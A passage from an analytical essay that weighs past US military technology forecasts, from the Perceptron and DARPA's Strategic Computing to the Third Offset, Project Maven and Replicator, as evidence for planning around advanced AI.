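These figures imply that the United States used about 18,000 guided munitions in each war. The guided share rose because it dropped about 200,000 fewer unguided ones in 2003. Iraq was a weaker enemy by then and the campaigns had different aims, so better weapons don't explain the whole reduction. Still, the United States overthrew a government with about an eighth of the munitions it had used to drive the same army out of Kuwait.

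Advocates also reply that critics judged a long change by its first decade. Krepinevich had noted that the shift from the trenches of the First World War to the mobile warfare of the Second took a generation. Marshall measured progress against those interwar years. In 1993 he thought the American military was "perhaps in 1922", and in 2008 he said it was still "not at 1930".

Some participants in a 2009 workshop that Marshall's office sponsored disagreed. They cited the rapid spread of precision weapons, and one thought the military had already reached the equivalent of the early 1960s. Marshall answered that they were measuring the wrong thing. The Iraqi army and the Taliban had no comparable weapons, so American forces could use precision to do familiar things more efficiently. Only an opponent with its own precision weapons and sensors would force the military to reorganize.

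Marshall's answer is consistent with what Krepinevich wrote in 1992, but it undermines the officials who promoted the RMA. If the military had not reached the equivalent of 1930 by 2008, the Joint Chiefs were wrong to expect a new way of fighting by 2010. It also makes the thesis difficult to refute, because an advocate can always say that a disappointing war came too early or involved the wrong enemy.

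Some advocates eventually made a more specific forecast. In December 2009 the analyst John Stillion suggested that once both sides had precision weapons, firepower might dominate movement and make battles costly and inconclusive, as on the Western Front after 1914. The slow fighting in Ukraine since late 2022, in which drones attack almost anything that moves near the front, resembles Stillion's forecast much more than full spectrum dominance. If that forecast was right, the revolution was real, but the Pentagon was wrong to assume that it would mainly benefit the United States.

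### Where the forecasts went wrong

Most of the components worked, including the guided bombs, the satellite navigation and the digital maps. The claim about certainty failed most clearly, because enemies used inexpensive countermeasures such as hiding, using decoys and staying off the radio. Speed helped in the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq but mattered much less against insurgents, who could choose when to fight. The claims about political results had the least support from the start, since neither Wal-Mart's warehouses nor the number of connections in a network was evidence that a defeated enemy would stop fighting.

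Krepinevich's four requirements help separate these failures from the technology. Daniels applied them to AI in December 2022 and found rapid but uneven technical progress, some early military systems, and almost no change in how American or Chinese forces operated or were organized. He concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape warfare fundamentally in the near term. His judgment of the technology is out of date because AI models have improved enormously since then, but better models alone are not enough to change how an army is organized.

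More capable AI might have fixed some of the problems of the 1990s and 2000s. Krepinevich complained that in 1991 the United States often failed to get the most useful information to the people who needed it, and software can help with that. It is harder to see how software could have warned the battalion at the Euphrates bridge about Iraqi units that no sensor had detected, or persuaded Iraqis to accept the government that followed Saddam Hussein.

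## Earlier waves of military artificial intelligence

The defense precedents most like AGI are the attempts to build intelligent machines that the American armed services have funded since the 1950s. Officials promised some of the abilities that AI companies promise now, such as seeing, understanding speech and planning, so their forecasts are easier to compare with current ones than promises about lasers are.

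### The Perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with Navy funding, demonstrated a program on an IBM computer that learned, after about 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. According to a Hoover Institution essay, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device, the Perceptron, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also said that a machine able to read and write would be ready in about a year, and that later models would recognize people and instantly translate speech.

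The enthusiasm came from Rosenblatt as well as the reporters. In an article that summer, he announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958).

The machine he went on to build, the Mark I, filled a room and saw through a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. In simplified form, it multiplied each incoming signal x by an adjustable weight w and compared the total with a threshold θ:

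answer = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise

When the answer was wrong, the machine raised or lowered the weights of the active signals to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold. This meant nobody had to write a rule describing a square, but in the usual procedure someone still had to tell the machine which answers were correct, so it needed more human training than Rosenblatt's article implied.

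A device with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some very simple tasks. Suppose it must answer 1 when exactly one of two signals is on, and 0 otherwise. It adds the weights of the signals that are on and answers 1 if the total is greater than a threshold, θ. Each weight must be greater than θ, so the two together are greater than 2θ. The device must also answer 0 when both signals are off, so θ can't be negative. When both signals are on, the total is therefore greater than θ, and the device wrongly answers 1. Minsky and Papert analyzed limits of this kind in their 1969 critique.

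Additional layers remove this limit, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until they adopted backpropagation in the 1980s. This method calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Even then, computers were too slow for large networks, as Lindsay notes in an earlier article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, and data was too scarce. Today's language models still learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors, but they have many layers and billions of weights.

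The newspaper's forecast was absurd for 1959, but it was a much better guide to where the method might lead, since an ordinary phone can now recognize faces and translate speech.

### Igloo White

Igloo White was an attempt to automate the search for targets. From late 1967 to early 1973, American aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Some sensors hung in the trees and picked up engine noise, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Circling aircraft relayed the signals to a computer center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

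The computers used the timing of the signals to predict where a convoy would be. If trucks took two minutes to travel between two sensors 500 meters apart, they were moving at 15 kilometers an hour and would be 2.5 kilometers farther along in ten minutes. Controllers could then send an aircraft to bomb that stretch of road.

In October 1969 Westmoreland predicted that computers would soon help forces locate, track and target an enemy almost instantly, and said that the Army should be no more than ten years away from the automated battlefield.

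The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970 and 1971. But Senate staff who visited Laos in 1971 reported that the previous year's claims far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. That alone doesn't disprove the claims, because North Vietnam kept importing trucks. Reconnaissance flights also found few wrecks, which was harder to explain, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" was carrying them off. Nobody established a reliable total. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam still invaded the south with hundreds of tanks.

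The sensors detected vehicles and the computers calculated their speed, but the system was much worse at distinguishing trucks from decoys and establishing what the bombs had hit. It contained hardly any AI, even by the standards of its day, so its failure is weak evidence about whether machines can think, though it is better evidence against trusting a military's own count of its successes.

### DARPA's plan for machine intelligence

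In 1983, the year of Reagan's speech on missile defense, DARPA began a program called Strategic Computing to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. In their history of the program, *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put its cost at an extra $1 billion over ten years. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its support before they had finished, and they complain that they never got full access to the agency's records.

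Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the program as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, faster computers would run better AI software, and this would eventually produce machine intelligence. He did not want to promise particular products because he thought nobody could predict where the research would lead.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought he could not sell the original plan to Congress. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper asked a recently hired computer scientist, Lynn Conway, to rewrite it. The new version emphasized one application for each service: a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes these as systems "intended to appeal to the military services".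 Cooper also wanted a schedule, which Kahn agreed to supply only if the document carried neither his name nor Conway's.

The dates were therefore partly a sales device, which fits Lin's account of overselling. Clinton Kelly, who organized the applications, asked computer vision researchers what milestones were reasonable and then raised their figures by about 20 percent. They objected, and the two sides compromised on goals the researchers still considered too hard.

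The October 1983 plan specified that the Army's vehicle would drive 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, avoid obstacles, scout a target and report back. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and a speed of 50 to 100 applications a second. The vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, about 250 to 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that computers of the time could execute.

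These gaps look like those physicists found in SDI's lasers, but the gaps in computing closed much faster. Faster computers did not bring machine intelligence, even though Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* judges that computing power grew about as quickly as the planners had expected.

### What the three applications achieved

The contractor Martin Marietta built the Army's vehicle, a large white box on eight wheels. In May 1985 it followed a road for 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace, and steered by camera for 870 of those meters. It later reached 20 kilometers an hour on a longer course. In the summer of 1987 it drove off-road around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned itself.

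The vehicle met its early milestones, but they were a poor measure of progress. According to Good Science Project, small changes in light or shadow made the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. Roland and Shiman report that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who ran a smaller vehicle, had to mark the edges of a park road with masking tape because their software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads.

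In late 1987 a Carnegie Mellon researcher on a review panel complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army had never shown much interest in it, and one officer objected that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target.

The pilot's associate combined five expert systems, which handled mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the tactical situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. In a simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, changed the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes. The Air Force was pleased and hoped to put a system in aircraft within three years, but the project faded around 1991. Besides being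 slow, the software could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would leave the aircraft. The expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which Lockheed's engineers tried to fix by having the software infer the pilot's intentions.

The Navy's software was the clearest success. DARPA's contractors set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could finish in 90 minutes some tasks that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the fleet was using one of its expert systems to monitor ships. The software was a useful planning aid for a well-defined job, but it was far short of the machine intelligence at the top of Kahn's pyramid.

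The underlying research was just as uneven. By the program's end, DARPA's contractors had met the original goal of recognizing 10,000 words of continuous speech and exceeded their targets for written language. Computer vision fell furthest short of its goals. Project Maven took up part of that problem again in 2017 with different methods.

### Why expert systems did not scale

Expert systems were supposed to do the reasoning in all three applications. By 1983 they had a good commercial record. In the mid-1980s, the computer maker Digital Equipment estimated that it was saving $40 million a year with an expert system that worked out how to configure its machines for each customer. Strategic Computing aimed for groups of cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules.

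Developers had to get those rules from human experts and write them down. According to Roland and Shiman, the developers of MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, needed 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person each year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take roughly 1,260 person-years. This estimate is too high, since MYCIN's developers were also inventing the technique, but it explains why DARPA wanted a faster method.

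In 1984 DARPA hired two young California companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build a general-purpose expert system, a ready-made reasoning program that users could fill with knowledge about any subject. IntelliCorp's contract called for software that could plan, learn from what it already knew, consider several hypothetical situations at once and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each ability separately, but nobody had combined them all in one program. Both companies produced useful parts, but neither could make them work together as promised.

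Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the two contractors were attempting something nobody knew how to do. He argued that each expert system succeeded through clever programming for one narrow subject, and that AI researchers had found no general principle that would carry over to other subjects. He refused to extend either contract.

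Faster computers could not make the approach work, because in many problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and 40 can combine in about a trillion. A program that has to check every combination can handle only ten more conditions on a computer a thousand times faster. AI researchers had already learned this in the 1960s, when programs that moved toy blocks around a table proved useless for larger problems.

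Teknowledge's former chief scientist, Frederick Hayes-Roth, concluded in 1993 that this generation of technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence". By then DARPA had reorganized what remained of Strategic Computing as "high performance computing" and dropped machine intelligence as its goal.

### The Gulf War logistics planner

The usual counterexample to this record is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which American planners used around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Moving an army overseas requires a schedule that lists every unit and cargo, its starting point, its arrival deadline and the ship or aircraft that will carry it. Changing one entry can make hundreds of others impossible. DART let planners edit the schedule and quickly test whether the available transport could meet it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook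 says that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and cut the time needed to produce a plan from weeks to hours.

The textbook also spread the claim that DART alone more than repaid DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI. Russell and Norvig attribute this claim to DARPA and give no calculation. Checking it would require estimating what the deployment would have cost without DART and deciding which spending counts as AI. Strategic Computing's $1 billion, for instance, also paid for chips and computers. DART was evidently useful, but the repayment claim, like the Air Force's truck counts, is an agency's favorable judgment of its own work and deserves similar skepticism.

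Successes like DART are also easy to leave out of the history of AI, because many AI researchers stopped calling a technique AI once it worked in practice. Roland and Shiman report that the AI pioneer Allen Newell worked on software for running an aircraft carrier. When a colleague asked him how much AI the finished system contained, he answered "none". A list of military AI projects that follows this usage will undercount the successes.

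### Failed dates and failed goals

Skeptics infer from this history that military AI is always about to arrive. Lindsay writes in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war "at machine speed" is ten years away "and it always will be". Repeated failure is good evidence for this view if each new attempt has roughly the same chance of success as the last. But computing power grew enormously between 1958 and the 2020s, and the leading method changed from hand-written rules to learning from data. Lindsay acknowledges that machine learning now does well at image recognition and translation, where the older methods did poorly.

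The change had already started inside Strategic Computing. DARPA also paid for Carnegie Mellon's NavLab, a van for testing driving software. In 1988 a graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated road images. It drove about as well as the university's hand-designed programs. In 1995 a successor that combined this approach with a simple model of the road did 98 percent of the driving from Washington to San Diego.

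Driving off-road took longer. In 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got farther than about 12 kilometers. The next year five vehicles completed a 212-kilometer course. Their task was easier than the one in the 1983 plan because they followed a marked route and did not have to scout a target, but they drove more than four times as far as the plan required.

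Five forecasts from these decades are definite enough to check. The table includes one by Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, about chess.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes world chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Automated battlefield | Westmoreland, 1969 | 1979 | Partly realized in the 2020s |
| Recognition of 10,000 words of continuous speech | DARPA, 1983 | 1993 | Met on time |
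| Vehicle drives itself 50 kilometers across country | DARPA, 1983 | 1993 | Distance exceeded in 2005, on a marked route |
| General-purpose expert system | DARPA, 1983 | 1993 | Never built |

Five cases are too few to give a failure rate. But in 1985 it was right to predict that the Army would not have its vehicle by 1993 and wrong to conclude that no computer would ever drive across a desert, since one did within 20 years. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature.

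A weakness of this reply to the skeptics is that only hindsight shows which goals were merely premature. Neural networks recovered once they had faster computers and more data. Expert systems, which had at least as many believers in 1985, also got faster computers, but they survive mostly as ordinary business software.

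## The Third Offset Strategy and its successors

The Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon announced in November 2014, put AI at the center of a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia. The name lasted about three years, but much of what the American military now does with AI began under the strategy or passed through offices that grew with it, so its full results are not yet known.

### The first two offsets

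An offset strategy uses a technological lead to cancel an opponent's advantage in something else, usually numbers. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, describe the two earlier strategies that officials took as models. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead. The threat to use them became less believable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. From the mid-1970s the Pentagon invested in precision-guided weapons and stealth, hoping to destroy the later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front.

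Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary who became the Third Offset's main advocate, said in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) that the United States had used offset strategies twice before and "we know it works". Nobody knows whether the earlier offsets worked, because the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe and might not have done so even without them. Gentile and colleagues add that nobody spoke of a "first offset" in the 1950s. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told them that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work give people permission to think differently.

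Work was also reasoning from a reference class, one as biased as the skeptics' lists of failed weapons, because he had picked two apparent successes and named them in hindsight. He knew of less successful cases. When someone asked him how infantry would survive against guided weapons, he brought up the Pentomic divisions of the 1950s and said the technology had been beyond the Army.

### Work's case for AI

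Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort on November 15, 2014, promising a "game-changing" strategy (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*). He named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing among the technologies to pursue (The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014)). His deputy, Robert Work, narrowed this list to AI and autonomy, which he hypothesized would bring "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" (Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016)).

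In his 2015 speech, Work argued that China and Russia were close to matching American guided weapons. American forces would have to cross an ocean under long-range missile fire and then fight an equally modern enemy, all while under cyberattack and jamming. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they switched on a radio.

Robert Work wanted machines that learn from data, computers that help commanders decide, wearable equipment for soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that keep working without GPS, all joined by a network. For example, a ship might fire seven missiles at an enemy fleet. One flies high to observe the fleet's defenses, detects something that isn't in its library, and reports it back. A learning machine proposes a response, the commander approves it, and the next seven missiles launch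 with updated software.

This is network-centric warfare with machine learning added, but Work claimed less for it than Owens or Cebrowski had. He conceded that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could protect such a network. Because companies were driving AI forward, he expected everyone to get it. He warned against counting on a lasting advantage, though a few minutes later he asked Congress to help "maintain a lasting advantage". In a later chapter, *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, he called the expected change an evolutionary step that might have revolutionary results.

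He still expected the United States to gain because of its people. He thought authoritarian governments would distrust their soldiers and automate everything, while Americans would combine human judgment with machines. He cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat both grandmasters and machines. That example is weaker now, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted more generally that the United States would keep an edge in AI and autonomy.

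Work was right about the technology. He reported that members of a Pentagon science panel believed, but could not prove, that AI had reached an inflection point, and AI improved enormously over the following decade. His forecasts about soldiers were less accurate. He guaranteed that infantry would soon have wearable electronics and heads-up displays. GAO reported in 2026 that the Army had produced nearly 10,000 headsets of this kind that do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. Work also said it would be shameful if, ten years later, the first thing through a breach in enemy defenses was not an unmanned system. In 2025 American soldiers were still practicing alongside robots in the California desert.

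### Small budgets and new offices

Work told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. The Pentagon's request to Congress two months later included about $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in 2017 and $18 billion over five years, so he may have meant a longer period. The $3.6 billion was about 0.6 percent of a $583 billion defense request.

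The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), one of two offices that did much of the strategy's practical work, opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 and bought from commercial companies. Navy SEALs asked it for better body armor because the first person through a door tended to get shot. DIUx instead found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who built a small drone that could fly into a room and map it. The contract cost $1.5 million, and the drone was ready within months.

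The Strategic Capabilities Office, which predated the Third Offset, found new uses for existing weapons. Its best-known project turned the SM-6, a missile for shooting down aircraft, into one that could also hit ships. The office's budget reportedly grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

These products were useful, but they were clearly not a new offset. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx, told Gentile and colleagues that the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal outright, so he pursued small wins. He also said that the drones mattered less than showing the Pentagon a faster way to buy things.

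### How the label disappeared

Work left in July 2017. Defense Secretary James Mattis considered the Third Offset a method for getting new capabilities, not a strategy, and he did not use its language (Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*). Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, chaired only one meeting of the committee that had steered the effort, and the committee last met in mid-2018.

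Gentile and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the Third Offset Strategy had offset Chinese and Russian weapons. They considered it a success in bringing the Pentagon closer to Silicon Valley and in shaping the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. They admitted that, viewed narrowly, it may have achieved little more than the RMA or "transformation" had.

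The historians acknowledge that the favorable part of this verdict rests heavily on interviews with people who had run the effort. It also concerns what officials thought and wrote, whereas an offset strategy is supposed to change what an enemy's weapons can do. By that standard, there was no success to report. Failure was also hard to establish, because nobody had defined success. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset foster innovation* observes that planners knew the end state of the first two offsets but not of the third.

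### Project Maven

Work's most lasting legacy is probably Project Maven, which he created by memorandum in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and he wanted software by the end of the year that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects. By December, units fighting the Islamic State had the first algorithms. Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested, and other companies took over.

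Maven later grew into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows sensor data, objects that algorithms have detected and possible targets on a single map. American officers used Maven's algorithms to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. That May the Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract, and a year later it raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that the system become a permanently funded program.

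The evidence on how well Maven works is mixed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied its use by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but this compares exercises with a war. The corps told Bloomberg that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Maven may save labor mainly by moving information between people quickly, which doesn't require very accurate recognition.

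In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed that an experimental Air Force program for recognizing missiles was right only about 25 percent of the time. This is a separate case from Maven, since Simpson did not present the program as part of it.

### From one AI project to the whole Pentagon

Pentagon leaders founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI across the armed services. A former Third Offset official traced the center directly to a briefing on Maven that Shanahan received. Its early projects included predicting helicopter breakdowns and mapping wildfires. In December 2019 a RAND team told Congress that the center lacked the authority and the control over money that its job required. The Pentagon merged it into a new Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022 and placed that office under its research chief in 2025. Congressional auditors found in 2022 that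 most of the AI intended for combat was still in development.

Joint all-domain command and control, which the Pentagon began in 2019, is even more ambitious. It would connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and use software to sort the data. Owens described a similar aim in 1996. Yet GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the Pentagon was still defining the effort nearly four years after it started.

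In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a first usable version existed. GAO audited the effort again a year later. According to its report, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Pentagon expected the concept to let commanders share and use data more quickly and easily, but six years in, the services were pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". GAO found that this approach was likely to deliver the capability much more slowly, "if at all", and recommended a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress.

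Hicks and the auditors could both be right, since a few headquarters can have working software while the services remain unconnected. But without agreed measures, nobody can say how much of the goal the Pentagon has reached. In April 2026, *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization*, an article in the US military magazine The Watch, still called the effort a cornerstone of cooperation with allies.

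### Replicator

Replicator had a clearer goal. On August 28, 2023, Hicks promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. She wanted to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Officials drew on the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces were using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month by some estimates.

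*Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Sherman, gives an insider's account. The team planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, was especially influential in judging that two years would be enough. The first systems reached units in the spring of 2024. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which made the money harder to arrange. Horowitz later argued, with Lauren Kahn, that adopting AI is slow.

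Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the Pentagon fielded less than half of its minimum goal. This confirms the Quincy Institute's doubts about the schedule. According to MeriTalk, officials also said they had put thousands more drones on contract, so the shortfall was partly a matter of timing.

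Cost may explain some of it. A billion dollars for 3,000 systems is about $330,000 each, including software, while many of Ukraine's small attack drones cost less than $1,000. The comparison is partly unfair to the Pentagon, because drones for a war over Taiwan would have to fly much farther. But the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists range among the open questions about the systems the Pentagon chose.

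Supporters say that Replicator succeeded in changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks and Sherman write that it "was never just about buying drones", much as Shah had said of DIUx. They did set out to reform procurement from the beginning, so they did not invent this defense afterward. But Replicator missed its public goal, which is the better test because it had a number and a date.

Replicator's second phase, for defending bases against small drones, went to a new task force in August 2025. The task force announced its first purchase on January 11, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026).

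### The AI-first strategy

Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is broader and more urgent than Replicator. One of its seven projects, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about an enemy's equipment into new weapons in hours instead of years. Others would give the Pentagon's roughly three million employees AI models and agents for everyday work.

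The Pentagon adopted the office tools quickly. In June 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same limit. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that first offered Google's Gemini model, and by February 2026 it counted more than a million users. No earlier program in this history reached so many people so fast. But the user count is only evidence that people tried the tool, and Hegseth's rule that new models be available within 30 days of their release also concerns access rather than results.

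Contract terms have already interfered with that rule. Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 Hegseth moved to bar the company from defense work as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Combat projects also have to go through the Pentagon's usual process for buying weapons. In July 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* found that the department "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget", and that some of its most expensive programs were postponing milestones. A drone that uses an AI model faces these difficulties, most of which the same model avoids when it is offered on a website.

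### Changing slogans or slow adoption

A skeptic can read the years since 2014 as a series of slogans that changed faster than the forces they described, each replaced before anyone had assessed its results. A more patient observer might see one long process of adoption under several names. If that is right, something substantial should survive each change of name.

| Purpose | Successive names | What carried over |
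|---|---|---|
| Buying from technology companies | DIUx (2015), Defense Innovation Unit (2018) | The office and its contracting methods |
| Spreading AI | Joint AI Center (2018), Chief Digital and AI Office (2022) | Staff and projects |
| Linking sensors and weapons | Network-centric warfare (1998), joint all-domain command and control (2019) | Mainly the goal |
| Fielding cheap drones | Replicator (2023), Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (2025) | Contracts and funding |

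The patient reading fits the offices and the software. The Defense Innovation Unit coordinated Replicator, the Strategic Capabilities Office wrote its secrecy rules, and Maven went from labeling video to helping run air strikes in seven years. The skeptical reading fits the fighting forces better, because the headsets are going into storage, the services' networks remain largely separate, and only hundreds of drones arrived.

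Neither reading is much evidence about when AGI will arrive. AI improved faster during these years than American combat units changed, so both readings count against forecasts that a much better model would quickly transform an army. They differ on what happens after a decade or two, which matters a great deal for AGI planning.

Drone deliveries could help decide between these two views. In December 2025 Hegseth promised American forces tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. If yearly deliveries keep rising even as programs are renamed, the Third Offset was an early stage of a real change. If deliveries stall and a new initiative sets a new target, the skeptics have the better case.

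Changes in staffing would be harder to dismiss as evidence. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, the Army should eventually reassign most of the people in its targeting cells and rewrite the doctrine they follow. An army that buys the software but keeps the same headquarters is fighting the same way, somewhat faster. This is why Krepinevich's definition of a revolution required new organizations.

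The explanation that adoption is slow also needs a deadline, because without one it can excuse any disappointment, as Marshall's comparisons with the 1920s did for the RMA. The framework GAO recommended for joint command and control would supply a deadline if the Pentagon published dates and measures and kept them when it renamed the effort.

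## Military technologies that did change warfare

Nearly every program described so far fell short of what its backers promised. Nuclear weapons, radar, precision-guided munitions, GPS and cheap drones all succeeded, but they are no fairer a sample for estimating how often military technologies fail. They are more useful for examining whether people at the time could have told the successes from the failures.

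All five drew doubts from people who knew something about the subject.

| Technology | Early promise | Informed doubt | First working demonstration | Large military effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One bomb does the damage of 1,800 tons of TNT | An admiral says it will never go off | July 1945 | August 1945 |
| Radar | Radio echoes reveal distant bombers | An air marshal wants proof before paying | February 1935 | Summer 1940 |
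| Laser-guided bombs | A few bombs destroy a small target | Earlier guided missiles do almost no damage | 1965 | 1972 |
| GPS | Users find their position within 10 meters | Auditors say the services chose satellites before defining the need | 1978 | 1991 |
| Cheap drones | A $500 aircraft hits a vehicle precisely | Many drones never reach their targets | About 2016, in Iraq | About 2023, in Ukraine |

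The time between demonstration and large effect ranged from three weeks for the atomic bomb to 13 years for GPS. Some of these intervals depend on how the technology is defined. Germany sank an Italian battleship with a radio-guided bomb in 1943, so guided weapons in general took much longer to have a large effect than laser-guided ones did.

### The atomic bomb and radar

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for it could be ready by the end of 1943. The first bomb came a year and a half after that date, and the uranium version needed much more material than predicted. But the explosion at Hiroshima was about eight times as powerful as the committee had forecast.

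Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told him in 1945 that the atomic bomb would "never go off" and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy had run the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, but his experience was with chemical explosives, which work on different principles. Scientists set off the first nuclear explosion in New Mexico on July 16, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

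Leahy also doubted that the bomb had helped defeat Japan, writing in his 1950 memoir that it had been "of no material assistance" because the Japanese were already beaten. Historians still argue about this, partly because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima. Leahy had been wrong to doubt that the bomb would work, but he may have been right about its effect on that war. Its effect on later strategy is much harder to dispute, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and, like the United States, reorganized its forces around nuclear weapons.

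Radar began with a question about a weapon that could not work. In early 1935 British officials asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether a "death ray" could disable enemy pilots. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated how much radio power it would take to heat a pilot's blood by a few degrees from five kilometers away. A wave sent out equally in all directions has by then spread over

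4π × (5,000 meters)² ≈ 300 million square meters

so a pilot who presented one square meter to it would receive about one part in 300 million of the energy. Engineers could focus the beam, but not nearly enough. A receiver on the ground, however, needs only a very faint echo, and Wilkins suggested using radio to detect aircraft instead.

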